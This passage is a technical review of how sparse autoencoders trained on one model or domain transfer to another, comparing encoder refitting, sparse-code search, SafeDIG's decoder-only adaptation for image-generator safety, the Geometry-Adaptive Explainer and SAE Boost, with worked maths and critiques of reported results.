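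Two differences also complicate the comparison between the two sets of latents. The chat-model version started closer to the true direction, which could explain some of its greater effect. Fitting randomly chosen sets of 64 latents in the same way would have been a useful control. The prompts also differed. The chat activations came from the last token of the chat template, the fixed text that separates a user's message from the response, while the base activations came from an ordinary line break, so some of the apparent drift may be a response to the template.

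### Latents that change more than activations

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* reports a result that at first seems to count against transfer. Fine-tuning Gemma 3 1B left its activations almost parallel to the originals, but the codes from a frozen SAE changed a great deal. These are the final similarities at layer 22 of 26, using an SAE with 262,144 latents:

| Fine-tuning task | Similarity of activations | Similarity of codes |
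|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence implies another | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.976 | 0.873 |

The tool-calling model had only 50 training examples, while the others had 2,000. At layer 7 the codes changed much less, with similarities between 0.87 and 0.95.

A supporter of the drift view could reply that the view predicts this, since drift means that the codes change while the dictionary stays valid. The paper gives a similar interpretation, that fine-tuning has altered the concepts active in the model and the SAE reveals changes hidden in the raw activations.

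However, two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.96 still differ by 28% of their length. Activations also tend to share a large common component, which raises their similarity. If the average activation accounted for 80% of the squared length, for example, subtracting it would lower a similarity of 0.96 to 0.80. The SAE's encoder subtracts a bias, which may remove much of this common component, so what remains may have changed considerably.

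The encoder can also exaggerate small changes. If a latent has a threshold of 1 and its pre-activation falls from 1.05 to 0.95, its output drops from 1.05 to zero. If two latents have nearly the same decoder vector, a slight change in the activation can switch one off and the other on, which changes the code substantially but barely changes the reconstruction.

The SAE needs refitting only if its encoder is misreading the activations. Reconstruction error would help show whether this is happening, but the paper doesn't report it. Adding random changes of the same size to the activations would also help, by showing how much of the change in the codes comes from the encoder's sensitivity.

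The paper also reports that fine-tuning disrupts latents unrelated to the task. For example, 40% of the latents that switched on or off at layer 22 in the sentence task had labels about computer code, though this is a tiny sample (4 of 10 latents). The change could be a side effect of fine-tuning, or those latents could respond to something in the new activations that their labels don't mention.

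### Whether chat training creates new concepts

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that exist only in the chat model. They used a crosscoder, an SAE trained on two models at once. Each latent has a single strength, computed from both models' activations, and a decoder vector for each model. A latent is "chat-only" if its decoder vector has a length close to zero for the base model but not for the chat model. Earlier researchers had suggested that these latents were concepts introduced by fine-tuning.

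Minder and colleagues showed that many chat-only latents resulted from the L1 penalty, which multiplies each latent's strength by the combined length of its two vectors, one for each model. If a concept contributes only a little to the base model's activations, training can reduce the penalty by shrinking the latent's base vector to zero. The penalty is also no higher when a shared concept is represented twice, by a chat-only latent for the chat model and by other latents for the base model.

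To detect these cases, they measured how well each chat-only latent explained the base model's reconstruction and its reconstruction error. A latent that explained either one well was probably not specific to the chat model. Most of the 3,176 chat-only latents in an L1 crosscoder trained on Gemma-2-2B failed this test, while most of those in a Batch TopK crosscoder passed.

The latents that passed match recognisable chat model behaviours, such as responding to requests for harmful instructions, false statements by the user or questions about the model's own feelings. They also affect what the model writes. Minder and colleagues added sets of latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's later layers and compared the predictions with the chat model's own. At the start of a response, adding the more chat-specific half of the top 3,176 latents in the Batch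 TopK crosscoder closed 50% of the gap, while adding the other half closed 6%.

A chat-only latent can have a direction that the base model already uses, so none of this shows that the chat-only latents have new directions. Suppose the base model has a direction for declining a request and uses it when a character in a story says no. After chat training, the model also uses that direction when someone asks how to build a bomb. The direction appears in both models on the story, so the crosscoder can give it a shared latent. But it appears only in the chat model on the bomb question, so the crosscoder needs a second, chat-only latent that has the same direction as its chat vector and no base vector.

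Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder cannot distinguish new latents from existing ones that have begun to activate on different inputs. To tell them apart, one could try to build each chat-only vector from a few vectors in a base SAE's dictionary, as Galichin and colleagues did for refusal. A good match would support reusing the dictionary, while a poor one would suggest that it needs new vectors. Even then, the base model might already have the direction without its SAE having learned it.

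Chat templates complicate this evidence too. About 40% of the chat-only latents activated mainly on template tokens. Substituting the chat model's activations into the base model on those tokens alone closed the gap at least as well as adding the more chat-specific half of the latents. Much of the difference between the models may therefore depend on a few fixed tokens that the base SAE was rarely or never trained on. Adding chat-formatted text to the target data would be an easy way to address this.

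Another result fits the view less well. Over full responses, adding every latent's contribution closed 59% of the gap, but giving the base model only the part of the chat activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more. The codes therefore missed much of what chat training changed, even though the crosscoder was trained on both models. A dictionary trained only on the base model would probably miss at least as much.

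### Refitting the encoder

If the dictionary is sound, the simplest way to correct the codes without changing it is to reset the thresholds. After training, a Batch TopK SAE replaces its limit of $k$ latents per token with one fixed threshold. Minder and colleagues estimate this threshold for their crosscoder by taking the smallest latent strength kept in each training batch and averaging over batches. Repeating the estimate on target-domain batches would bring L0 back to about $k$ without further training.

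With JumpReLU, it would be a mistake to adjust each latent's threshold until the latent is active as often as it was on the source domain. If the latent's concept is more common in the new domain, the adjustment would hide the change that the drift view predicts.

It is better to ask whether activating the latent improves the reconstruction enough to justify the extra latent. Let $r$ be what the other latents leave unexplained, and let $d$ be the latent's decoder vector, with length one. Activating the latent at strength $p$ changes the squared error by

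$$\|r - p\,d\|^2 - \|r\|^2 = p^2 - 2p\,(d\cdot r)$$

If the encoder measures the strength correctly, then $p = d\cdot r$ and using the latent reduces the error by $p^2$. With a penalty of $\lambda$ for each active latent, the latent is worth using when $p^2 > \lambda$, so the best threshold is $\sqrt{\lambda}$. In practice the pre-activation is only an estimate of $d\cdot r$, so the thresholds need fitting to target data.

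If a latent's encoder row responds to the wrong inputs, resetting its threshold cannot help. Encoder-only fine-tuning can help because it also changes the encoder rows and biases, but it cannot add a missing decoder vector.

Encoder-only fine-tuning can also fail when every decoder vector is correct. Suppose three unit decoder vectors point 120° apart in a plane, and each encoder row equals its decoder vector. In the source domain, only one concept appears at a time, always at strength 1. The encoder sets the matching latent to 1 and the others to 0, so every reconstruction is exact.

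In the target domain the concepts appear in pairs. The dot product of two different vectors is −0.5, so when the first two concepts occur together, each lowers the other's pre-activation from 1 to 0.5. The encoder activates the right latents at half strength, which gives a squared error of 0.25. Doubling the encoder rows reconstructs every pair exactly, but a concept on its own then gets a strength of 2, and the source error rises from 0 to 1. Refitting the encoder to the target domain therefore makes the encoder worse on the source domain, even though the same dictionary is correct for both.

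### Solving for each code separately

Another option is to discard the encoder and search for the best code for each activation. With the decoder bias already subtracted from $x$ and the decoder vectors as the columns of $D$, one standard method starts with every strength at zero and repeats the update

$$z \leftarrow \max\!\left(0,\; z + \eta\left[D^{\top}(x - Dz) - \lambda\right]\right)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\lambda$ the sparsity penalty. Each step raises the latents whose vectors match what is still unexplained and lowers the others.

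The first step is the same calculation as a ReLU encoder with decoder vectors for rows, apart from the step size and a constant bias. Later steps correct for the overlap between latents. In the three-vector example, with a step size of 1 and a negligible penalty, the strengths for a pair of concepts are 0.5 after one step, 0.75 after two and 0.875 after three, approaching the correct value of 1. The strength for a single concept is correct after the first step and does not change. The search therefore handles both domains. Because it changes no weights, it needs no target data for training and causes no forgetting.

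 Researchers call the cost of using an encoder instead the amortisation gap. For an encoder $f$ and a decoder $D$, it is the encoder's loss minus the lowest possible loss, $R(D)$ from the previous section:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\|x - D f(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda\|f(x)\|_1\right] - R(D)$$

The amortisation gap is zero only if the encoder returns the best code for every activation, as *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) explains. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that a standard SAE encoder cannot do this when there are more concepts than activation dimensions and the encoder must handle every combination of up to $K$ concepts, with $K$ at least 2. The proof covers cases in which a full search would recover the right code.

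Searching for codes with an SAE's dictionary is an established technique. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes replacing the encoder with gradient pursuit, a search that adds latents one at a time, so that the number of active latents could be varied without retraining the SAE. Neither this use of gradient pursuit nor the experiments by O'Neill and colleagues addressed a change of domain, and *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) still listed the effect of such a change on sparse coding as an open question.

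In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from known concepts, trained SAEs on some combinations of those concepts and tested them on held-out combinations. For instance, the training data might pair the first concept with the second and the second with the third, while the test data pairs the first with the third. This kind of shift should suit the drift view best, because the target domain contains no new concepts.

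The SAEs failed on the new combinations, and replacing their encoders with a full search did not fix this. The same search worked almost perfectly when the researchers gave it the true dictionary. They concluded that the SAEs' decoder vectors pointed in substantially wrong directions. So a dictionary can reconstruct its source domain well enough to look correct and still be a poor basis for adaptation.

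A dictionary learned from artificial data can be checked against the true one, but a real SAE may have better or worse vectors than those learned this way. Evidence from language models is mixed. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) cites an experiment on Pythia-160M, a small language model, in which better inference made latents more selective for the tested concepts and generally made interventions on those latents more effective. These gains suggest that the encoder is sometimes part of the problem, but they do not show that a full search helps in a new domain.

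The search is more work to run too, since it takes many steps per token where an encoder takes one. It also requires rechecking labels and classifiers based on the old codes, as encoder-only fine-tuning does.

A full search would still help explain the 9% gap that Galichin and colleagues found between their transferred SAEs and those trained on chat models. They compared complete SAEs, so the gap could come from the encoder, the dictionary or both. Running the search with each dictionary on the same chat activations, at the same L0, would separate their effects. If the base dictionary did as well as the chat dictionary, refitting the encoder or replacing it with a search could close the gap. If it did clearly worse, changing the encoder alone would not close it.

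## The view that the encoder transfers and the decoder must be retrained

In SafeDIG, a system they published in May 2026 to prevent image generators from producing harmful pictures, Xue and colleagues train an SAE on known kinds of harm, then freeze its encoder and retrain its decoder for a new kind. The drift view instead keeps the decoder dictionary and looks for problems in the encoder. Retraining only the decoder makes sense if different kinds of harm share signs that the same latents can detect but the model represents those signs along different directions for each kind.

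SafeDIG is designed for diffusion transformers, which start from random noise and use the prompt to guide its removal over a series of steps until an image remains. An SAE inside the generator can change the activations during these steps, which may make the image safer without blocking the prompt.

### How SafeDIG works

Xue and colleagues consider placing the SAE in three parts of the model. The text encoder processes only the prompt. The middle blocks of the generator process text and image in separate streams that influence each other. The late blocks merge the two streams and have the most direct effect on the final image.

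At a given position, SafeDIG works as follows:

1. Rewrite each harmful prompt as a safe one that is otherwise as similar as possible. For example, a violent scene becomes a peaceful one with the same layout and style.
2. Run both prompts and subtract the harmful prompt's activation from the safe prompt's.
3. Train an SAE on these differences for the six source categories, using squared error and an L1 penalty.
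4. Freeze the encoder and fine-tune the decoder on 64 or 256 target-domain samples, depending on the position, for a single pass through the data. Replay supplies 20% of the training mixture.
5. During generation, run the generator's activations through the adapted SAE and use its output to change them.

The last step uses one of two operations, Blend or Repel. With $E$ for the encoder, $D$ for the decoder and $m$ for a mask that keeps only the latents associated with harm, they are

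$$\text{Blend:}\quad a' = (1-\beta)\,a + \beta\,D(E(a))$$

$$\text{Repel:}\quad a' = a - \gamma\,\big[D(m \odot E(a)) - a\big]$$

Blend moves the activation partway towards the SAE's reconstruction. Repel reconstructs only the harmful part and moves the activation away from it.

Repel can amplify harmless content without reducing harmful content, because its formula also adds $\gamma a$ to the activation. Suppose the activation is (2, 1), the second entry carries the harmful content, and the SAE identifies it perfectly as (0, 1). With $\gamma = 0.5$, Repel gives (3, 1), so the harmful content shrinks only relative to the rest. Subtracting half of the harmful part would have given (2, 0.5). An appendix to the paper defines Repel differently, as moving away from the full reconstruction, and the paper doesn't specify which version produced its results.

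Before training any SAE, a component called the router ranks each combination of position and operation by a weighted sum of four terms:

$$\text{score} = w_1\,S_{\text{sem}} + w_2\,S_{\text{bind}} + w_3\,S_{\text{stab}} - w_4\,C$$

The semantic score $S_{\text{sem}}$ measures how well the activation differences match a text representation of the harm category, and the binding score $S_{\text{bind}}$ measures how well they match the image's representation. The stability score $S_{\text{stab}}$ is higher when the operation changes different activations by similar amounts. The penalty $C$ grows with the size of the activations, the running time and the strength of the intervention. The main results use the top-ranked combination, but Xue and colleagues don't report which one that was or what weights they gave the four terms.

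### Reasons for freezing the encoder

Xue and colleagues describe the encoder as a reusable set of safety features and the decoder as a map from those features to the activations of a particular domain. They also argue that training only the decoder should reduce overfitting when target examples are scarce, because there are fewer weights to fit.

The overfitting argument supports freezing half of the SAE, but it applies equally to either half, since the encoder and decoder have almost the same number of weights. Training only the decoder still means fitting about 17 million weights, because SafeDIG by default compresses activations to 1,024 entries and uses 16 latents per entry. The low learning rate and single pass through the data may limit overfitting more than the frozen encoder does.

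The central hypothesis is that safety features are reusable. As support, the paper reports that automatic detectors flag images even in less common categories, such as harms related to policy and finance, and infers that different harms share visual cues. But the detectors examine finished images, while an SAE's encoder reads activations inside the generator and could miss cues that are obvious in the picture.

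The paper is also inconsistent about the loss for decoder training. The main text includes a stability term, while an appendix gives reconstruction error alone as the default and suggests an optional term to keep the codes from drifting. The optional term would have no effect with the encoder frozen.

### Results on image generators

Xue and colleagues tested SafeDIG on i2p, a benchmark of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce harmful images, with sexual content as the target domain and ten images per prompt. They counted an image as unsafe if either NudeNet or Q16 flagged it. NudeNet looks for nudity, and Q16 compares the image with stored representations of safe and unsafe content.

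These are the unsafe rates without protection and with the full system, in percent:

| Generator and measure | Sexual content | All seven categories |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Dev, prompts | 44.56 → 30.29 | 53.97 → 38.01 |
| FLUX.1 Dev, images | 16.49 → 7.98 | 24.74 → 11.51 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, prompts | 68.00 → 44.71 | 77.79 → 55.36 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, images | 29.63 → 16.23 | 45.71 → 25.69 |

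These reductions are large, and every source category also improved. SafeDIG did better than four existing protection methods, but it had adapted to sexual content, while at least three of the others received no examples or keywords for it. Xue and colleagues also had to modify all four methods because none was built for diffusion transformers. One of them, SAFREE, raised the share of unsafe images on FLUX.1 Dev from 24.74% to 30.06%, which suggests that it was poorly suited to the generator.

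The test probably also included prompts that the SAE had trained on, because the training prompts came from i2p and the evaluation covered the whole benchmark. A supplementary experiment gives some evidence that this overlap mattered little for the target domain. A middle-block SAE was adapted on MMA, a separate set of adversarial prompts for sexual content, and then tested on i2p. The unsafe rate for sexual content was 12.02% of images, compared with 11.79% after adapting on i2p itself. There is no similar check for the source prompts.

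### How much the decoder and the position contribute

To find out what decoder training contributes, one has to look at the ablations, which remove or fix parts of the system. These are the unsafe rates on FLUX.1 Dev, in percent:

| System | Sexual content, prompts | Sexual content, images | All categories, prompts | All categories, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 44.56 | 16.49 | 53.97 | 24.74 |
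| Text encoder, original decoder | 50.11 | 13.93 | 56.25 | 19.74 |
| Text encoder, adapted decoder | 44.67 | 12.94 | 56.03 | 20.51 |
| Middle blocks, original decoder | 51.22 | 16.17 | 60.69 | 24.25 |
| Middle blocks, adapted decoder | 43.44 | 11.79 | 54.28 | 18.93 |
| Late blocks, original decoder | 51.00 | 15.88 | 57.58 | 21.76 |
| Late blocks, adapted decoder | 46.78 | 14.69 | 60.11 | 24.40 |
| Router without an SAE | 42.11 | 11.97 | 46.46 | 16.86 |
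| Full system | 30.29 | 7.98 | 38.01 | 11.51 |

Adapting the decoder reduced the unsafe rate for sexual content at all three positions. The overall share of unsafe images fell from 24.25% to 18.93% in the middle blocks but rose from 21.76% to 24.40% in the late blocks. Xue and colleagues suggest that late activations mix harmful content with fine visual detail, which makes changes there less reliable. In the middle blocks, adaptation also reduced the damage to image quality. FID, a measure of how much generated images differ from a reference set, fell from 9.90 to 6.36.

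But the adapted middle-block SAE did not reduce the share of prompts that produced at least one unsafe image out of ten, which was 54.28% with the SAE and 53.97% without it. Among prompts that did, the average number of unsafe images fell from about 4.6 in ten to 3.5, so any single image is less likely to be unsafe with the SAE.

The full system did much better than this. None of these three positions came close to its results, so the choice among them cannot explain the difference. The router may have chosen another block or the other operation, or prompt filtering may explain the difference.

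The result for the router without an SAE makes filtering more plausible. According to the main text, the router only ranks places and methods for intervening, so it should have no effect without an SAE. Yet it cut the overall share of unsafe images from 24.74% to 16.86%, about 60% of the full system's reduction. An appendix describes scoring each prompt against a list of unsafe concepts to decide whether to "allow", "detox" or "drop" it. If the experiments used this rule, much of the improvement could come from rewriting or rejecting prompts, which doesn't involve SAEs. The paper doesn't explain the rule or clarify whether the experiments used it.

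The SAE probably still contributes to the full system. For sexual content, the router alone reduced the share of unsafe prompts from 44.56% to 42.11%, while the full system reduced it to 30.29%. But the paper doesn't test the full system with the original decoder, so it is unclear how much retraining the decoder contributed to the larger reduction.

The paper also doesn't compare ways of retraining the SAE. None of its experiments, including those in the appendices, trains the encoder alone or the whole SAE on target data. The results therefore show that training the decoder sometimes helps, but not that freezing the encoder is better than training it.

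### Violence as the target

Xue and colleagues repeated the position experiment with violence as the target and sexual content among the source categories. The failure in the late blocks was worse. Adapting the decoder raised the share of unsafe images for violent prompts from 21.90% to 29.59%, above the 23.65% without protection.

Adaptation helped much less in the middle blocks. The unsafe rate for violence fell only from 18.36% to 17.90% of images, and the overall rate from 19.17% to 18.84%. The paper treats this as confirmation that middle-block transfer works. The adapted middle-block SAE had the lowest overall rates of the three positions, although the adapted text-encoder SAE produced slightly fewer unsafe images for violent prompts (17.69%). But the middle-block SAE achieved nearly all of its reduction in unsafe images without adaptation.

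Comparing the two experiments is revealing. Here are the unsafe rates for middle-block SAEs, in percent of images:

| SAE | Sexual content | Violence | All categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without sexual content, not adapted | 16.17 | 23.61 | 24.25 |
| Trained without sexual content, adapted to it | 11.79 | 17.91 | 18.93 |
| Trained without violence, not adapted | 11.56 | 18.36 | 19.17 |
| Trained without violence, adapted to it | 12.46 | 17.90 | 18.84 |

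Decoder-only fine-tuning seems to work well for sexual content. Adapting the decoder gave almost the same rate (11.79%) as including sexual content in the SAE's original training (11.56%). This is the paper's closest comparison between decoder-only fine-tuning and training the whole SAE on the target.

However, the SAE that had never trained on violence protected against it better than the SAE that had, with rates of 18.36% and 23.61%. Sexual content may be especially useful training data for every category. Or perhaps SAEs vary a lot from one training run to the next, in which case the improvement from 24.25% to 18.93% could partly reflect a poor starting point. Xue and colleagues used a single random seed, and they would need to repeat the training with several seeds to distinguish these explanations.

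The experiment with MMA prompts also had mixed results. After its decoder was adapted to these prompts, the middle-block SAE reduced the share of unsafe MMA images from 15.49% to 13.32%, but the share of prompts with at least one unsafe image rose from 46.34% to 52.05%. SAEs at the other two positions made both measures worse.

### An SAE trained on differences

Most SAEs train on the activations they will later process, but SafeDIG trains its SAE on differences between the activations for a harmful prompt and a safe one. Subtraction removes much of what the two prompts share, such as subject and style, so the SAE can devote its latents to what makes one prompt harmful. During generation, however, there is no safe prompt for comparison, and the SAE processes whole activations. The encoder therefore has to work on a type of input it was never trained on, even in the source domain.

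Suppose a safe prompt gives the activation (3, 1) and its harmful counterpart gives (3, 2), so the second entry measures the harmful content. Subtracting the harmful activation from the safe one gives (0, −1). A latent with the encoder row (0, −1) and no bias activates on this difference, with a pre-activation of 1. On the whole activations its pre-activations are −1 and −2, so a ReLU latent outputs zero for both. The latent would have learned the difference between safe and harmful images but would be useless during generation. A latent that responds to something the safe prompt adds could still work.

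Blend may be able to steer the generator even if every latent is silent. In that case the SAE's output is just the decoder bias, and Blend gives

$$a' = (1-\beta)\,a + \beta\,b_{\text{dec}}$$

Most decoders have a bias, and training moves it towards the average of whatever the latents leave unexplained. If the latents are silent, this is the average difference between safe and harmful activations, which is a standard steering vector. Galichin and colleagues used a similar difference of averages, with the opposite sign, to find their refusal direction. Fine-tuning the decoder on sexual content would move the bias towards the average difference for that content, which could make images safer even if the encoder contributed nothing.

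Xue and colleagues don't report the simple control of adding the average difference to the activations without an SAE. If that worked as well as SafeDIG, their results would not be evidence that the encoder transfers.

For the same reason, their results may not carry over to ordinary SAEs. If an SAE reconstructs whole activations perfectly, Blend leaves them unchanged. The better the decoder fits the target domain, the less Blend changes the activations.

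The two domains' data also differed in guidance scale, a setting unrelated to harm that controls how closely an image follows its prompt. The source activations came from images generated at 7.0 or 7.5, and the target activations came from images generated at 4.0. The tests used 7.0, so the decoder had adapted to activations from a different setting from the one tested.

### Gains without a new domain

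Training the decoder in the middle blocks helped the source categories about as much as the target. The share of unsafe images fell by 27% for sexual content (the target), 27% for self-harm and 24% for violence, although source examples made up only a fifth of the training mixture. What the decoder learned about sexual content may have applied to other harms, or the training may have corrected a fault the SAE already had.

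One such fault is feature suppression, the tendency of an L1 penalty to make latent strengths too small. Take a concept that is present at strength $g$ and a latent that detects it perfectly. With a penalty weight of $c$, training chooses the latent's strength $z$ to minimise

$$(g - z)^2 + c\,z$$

The minimum is at $z = g - c/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $c = 0.2$, a concept at strength 1 gets a latent strength of 0.9 and one at strength 0.5 gets 0.4, so weaker concepts lose a larger share of their strength.

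A 2024 experiment measured the effect in SAEs for the six layers of Pythia-70m, a small language model. In every layer but the last, the reconstructions averaged less than 90% of the length of the original activations. To correct this, the experimenter gave each latent an adjustable multiplier between the encoder and the decoder, then fine-tuned different parts of the SAEs without the sparsity penalty. The fine-tuning text came from the same dataset as the original training text, so the domain did not change.

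The table shows the average improvement over the original SAEs. Perplexity measures the model's prediction error, and the gap is the increase in perplexity caused by replacing activations with reconstructions.

| Training | Reduction in squared error | Reduction in perplexity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Continued training with the original loss | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Multipliers only | 6.0% | 15.6% |
| Multipliers and decoder bias | 6.1% | 16.2% |
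| Multipliers, decoder vectors and decoder bias | 8.8% | 24.1% |

Changing the strengths alone produced well over half of the improvement. The decoder vectors hardly rotated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.983 to the originals. The variants that trained any part of the encoder activated far more latents, and the experimenter concluded that freezing the encoder was necessary to keep the codes sparse. This is weak evidence against encoder training in general, because the fine-tuning used neither a sparsity penalty nor a TopK rule.

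Decoder training cannot fix every error in activation strength. If a concept is rare, interference from other concepts may cause many of its latent's activations. The best multiplier for the latent is then a compromise between the true and false activations, which leaves the true ones too weak. Only a better encoder could separate the two. This is a particular problem for adaptation, since concepts that are common in the target domain may have been rare in the source.

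SafeDIG's SAE may well have feature suppression. Xue and colleagues train it with an L1 penalty, then fine-tune the decoder without one, much as in the 2024 experiment. Some of the gain they attribute to transfer may therefore come from restoring feature strengths that the penalty had reduced. Fine-tuning the decoder for the same number of steps on source data alone would test this. If the unsafe rate for sexual content fell just as far, the target data would have been unnecessary.

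### The Geometry-Adaptive Explainer

Tests on language models are more informative about decoder-only adaptation, because they use ordinary activations and compare it with retraining. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that changes the decoder vectors and bias but leaves the encoder, and therefore the codes, unchanged.

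Their idea is that a model's activations vary mainly along a limited number of directions, and that a new domain changes which directions those are. They find the $r$ most important directions in the target activations and the $r$ most important directions in the decoder dictionary. Each set of directions defines a subspace. With $\Pi$ for the matrix that projects activations onto a subspace, the distance between the two is

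$$\Delta = \|\Pi_{\text{target}} - \Pi_{\text{dec}}\|_F$$

where the subscript $F$ means the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Lim and colleagues call this distance the faithfulness gap. They prove that it limits how much accuracy is lost when target activations are projected onto the dictionary's subspace instead of the best subspace of the same size:

$$\frac{\lambda_r - \lambda_{r+1}}{2}\,\Delta^2 \;\le\; \text{extra error} \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_1 - \lambda_d}{2}\,\Delta^2$$

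Here $\lambda_1$ to $\lambda_d$ are the average squared sizes of the activations along their $d$ main directions, from largest to smallest. For example, suppose activations have two uncorrelated entries with average squares of 4 and 1, and $r = 1$. The best single direction is the first axis. If the dictionary's main direction is 30° away from it, $\Delta^2$ is 0.5, and the extra error and both bounds equal 0.75.

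The method has two steps:

1. Rotate the dictionary's main subspace onto that of the target activations, choosing the rotation that changes the decoder vectors least. This discards the part of each vector that lies outside the main subspace.
2. Refit the decoder to target activations by least squares, with penalties for leaving the target subspace and for moving away from the rotated vectors.

Both steps have exact solutions, so neither needs gradient training. The adaptation used about 2,000 target activations and took 0.5 seconds for GPT-2 Small and 2.9 seconds for Pythia-1.4B, not counting the search for good settings.

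Unlike gradient training, the rotation also changes the vectors of latents that don't activate on the target data. It could therefore damage reconstruction on the source domain, but Lim and colleagues don't test a target-adapted decoder on source text. A user could avoid this by keeping both decoders and choosing between them, since both work with the same codes.

### Results on language models

Lim and colleagues tested the method on TopK SAEs and on transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer component's output from its input. The target domains were web text collected after the models' training, financial filings, and prompts designed to cause hallucinations. The competing methods included fine-tuning the SAE on 5 million target tokens, retraining it from scratch on 100 million, and adding a residual SAE as Koriagin and colleagues do.

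The measures were the change in cross-entropy caused by the reconstruction and a score called comprehensiveness. To compute this score, the researchers remove the 32 most important latents and measure how far the model's score for the target token falls. They then divide by the size of the change from removing every latent. These are the results for SAEs on financial filings:

| Method | GPT-2, comprehensiveness | GPT-2, change in cross-entropy | Pythia, comprehensiveness | Pythia, change in cross-entropy |
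|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.667 | 0.0089 | 1.690 | 0.0170 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.687 | 0.0068 | 1.832 | 0.0131 |
| Retraining from scratch | 0.797 | 0.0065 | 1.848 | 0.0261 |
| Residual SAE | 0.650 | 0.0098 | 1.598 | 0.0152 |
| Geometry-Adaptive Explainer | 0.809 | 0.0037 | 1.946 | 0.0098 |

The method also did best or nearly best on the other two domains. On a public SAE for Llama-3.1-8B, a larger language model, it reduced the change in cross-entropy on the hallucination prompts from 0.0652 to 0.0602 in about 30 seconds. Fine-tuning reduced it to 0.0609 but took more than five hours. Adapting the decoder alone can therefore match ordinary fine-tuning in a small fraction of the time, at least for shifts this mild. None of the experiments involved a new language, where Koriagin and colleagues saw the largest loss of explained variance.

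The size of the advantage is uncertain for several reasons. Lim and colleagues chose the method's settings separately for each domain using the measures they report, though on different prompts. They used one random seed and gave no error bars for the main comparisons. In a GPT-2 transcoder test on the hallucination prompts, doubling the number of target activations from 2,048 to 4,096 raised the change in cross-entropy from 0.0014 to 0.0121, and doubling it again lowered the change to 0.0018. This variation is larger than the method's lead over fine-tuning in the same test.

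Comprehensiveness is also hard to interpret above 1. Pythia's comprehensiveness of 1.946 means that removing 32 latents lowered the token's score almost twice as much as removing all the latents did. The other latents must have lowered the token's score on balance, so higher comprehensiveness doesn't necessarily mean a better explanation. On Pythia, retraining from scratch gave a worse change in cross-entropy than no adaptation, which suggests that the retrained SAE had too little training to be a strong baseline.

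The evidence for the geometric explanation is weaker than the evidence for the method. On the hallucination prompts, Lim and colleagues tried each step separately with a GPT-2 transcoder:

| Steps used | Faithfulness gap | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 7.63 | 0.74 |
| Rotation only | 0 | 0.44 |
| Least squares only | 5.88 | 0.85 |
| Both | 1.59 | 0.96 |

Completely closing the gap between the subspaces made comprehensiveness much worse. Fitting the decoder to the fixed codes by least squares, without aligning the subspaces, left most of the gap but still reduced the change in cross-entropy from 0.0473 to 0.0058, close to the 0.0014 from both steps together. In this test, the least-squares fit mattered more than the alignment. But for the GPT-2 SAEs, the settings that worked best on all three domains used only the rotation that aligns the subspaces.

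The gap is a poor measure of how well an SAE fits a domain. With 64 directions, the GPT-2 SAE had a gap of 9.76 on its source domain, 9.75 on newer web text and 10.98 on financial filings. Two random subspaces of this size would have a gap of about 10.8, so the SAE's main subspace was poorly aligned even with the data it had trained on. A dictionary with 24,576 vectors in a 768-dimensional space can reconstruct activations in many directions that its main subspace leaves out.

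The method also improved results without a change of domain. When Lim and colleagues applied it to unseen text from the models' own training data, comprehensiveness rose from 1.011 to 1.109 for the GPT-2 transcoder and from 1.438 to 1.508 for the Pythia SAE. They suggest that even a small sample from the same source has its own geometry. As with feature suppression, refitting the decoder might also correct errors from the original training. In either case, some of the improvement on new domains would not be specific to those domains.

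Lim and colleagues leave encoder adaptation to future work, so they don't test whether training only the encoder would do better. They do provide evidence of a problem with decoder training, which can change what a latent does without changing when it activates. In one GPT-2 example, the correct next word was "American". Three selected latents together favoured unrelated words over nationalities before adaptation (a score of −0.55), but favoured nationalities afterwards at the same strengths (1.39).

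A broader test suggests that reversals like this are uncommon. The researchers chose latents for nationalities, first names and professions using source text and the original decoder, then measured their effects on the hallucination prompts. The effects had the same direction before and after adaptation in 93% to 96% of cases, and their sizes correlated at 0.86 to 0.93. Most labels for what these latents do would therefore still apply with the new decoder, but anyone who relies on a particular latent for steering should test it again.

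## The view that both parts should be kept and new features added

Retraining the decoder can damage latents that the source domain still uses, and retraining the encoder cannot add a vector that the dictionary lacks. Keeping the old encoder and decoder unchanged and adding latents for the new domain avoids both problems. The third-axis latent in the three-axis example is one such addition.

Old latents are also worth keeping because labelling them takes a lot of work. *SharedSAE* (2026), a paper on using one set of latents for several language models, points out that the published Gemma Scope SAEs have millions of latents that need automated descriptions. It proposes training a separate encoder and decoder for each new model while keeping the shared latents and their descriptions fixed. This preserves the descriptions, but new latents are still needed for concepts that the existing ones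 don't cover.

### How SAE Boost works

Koriagin and colleagues call their version of this approach SAE Boost. It has five steps:

1. Train an SAE on general text, or take a published one, and freeze it.
2. Run target-domain text through the language model and compute the frozen SAE's error on each activation, $e = x - \hat{x}$.
3. Train a second SAE, the residual SAE, to predict $e$. It has 1,024 latents, and Batch TopK keeps an average of 5 active per token, compared with 50 for the first SAE.
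4. Replace the Batch TopK rule in each SAE with fixed thresholds, estimated on the text that SAE was trained on.
5. Add the two outputs.

The residual SAE and the combined reconstruction are

$$\hat{e} = W_{\text{dec}}^{\text{res}}\,\sigma\!\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\text{res}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}^{\text{res}}\right), \qquad x \approx \hat{x} + \hat{e}$$

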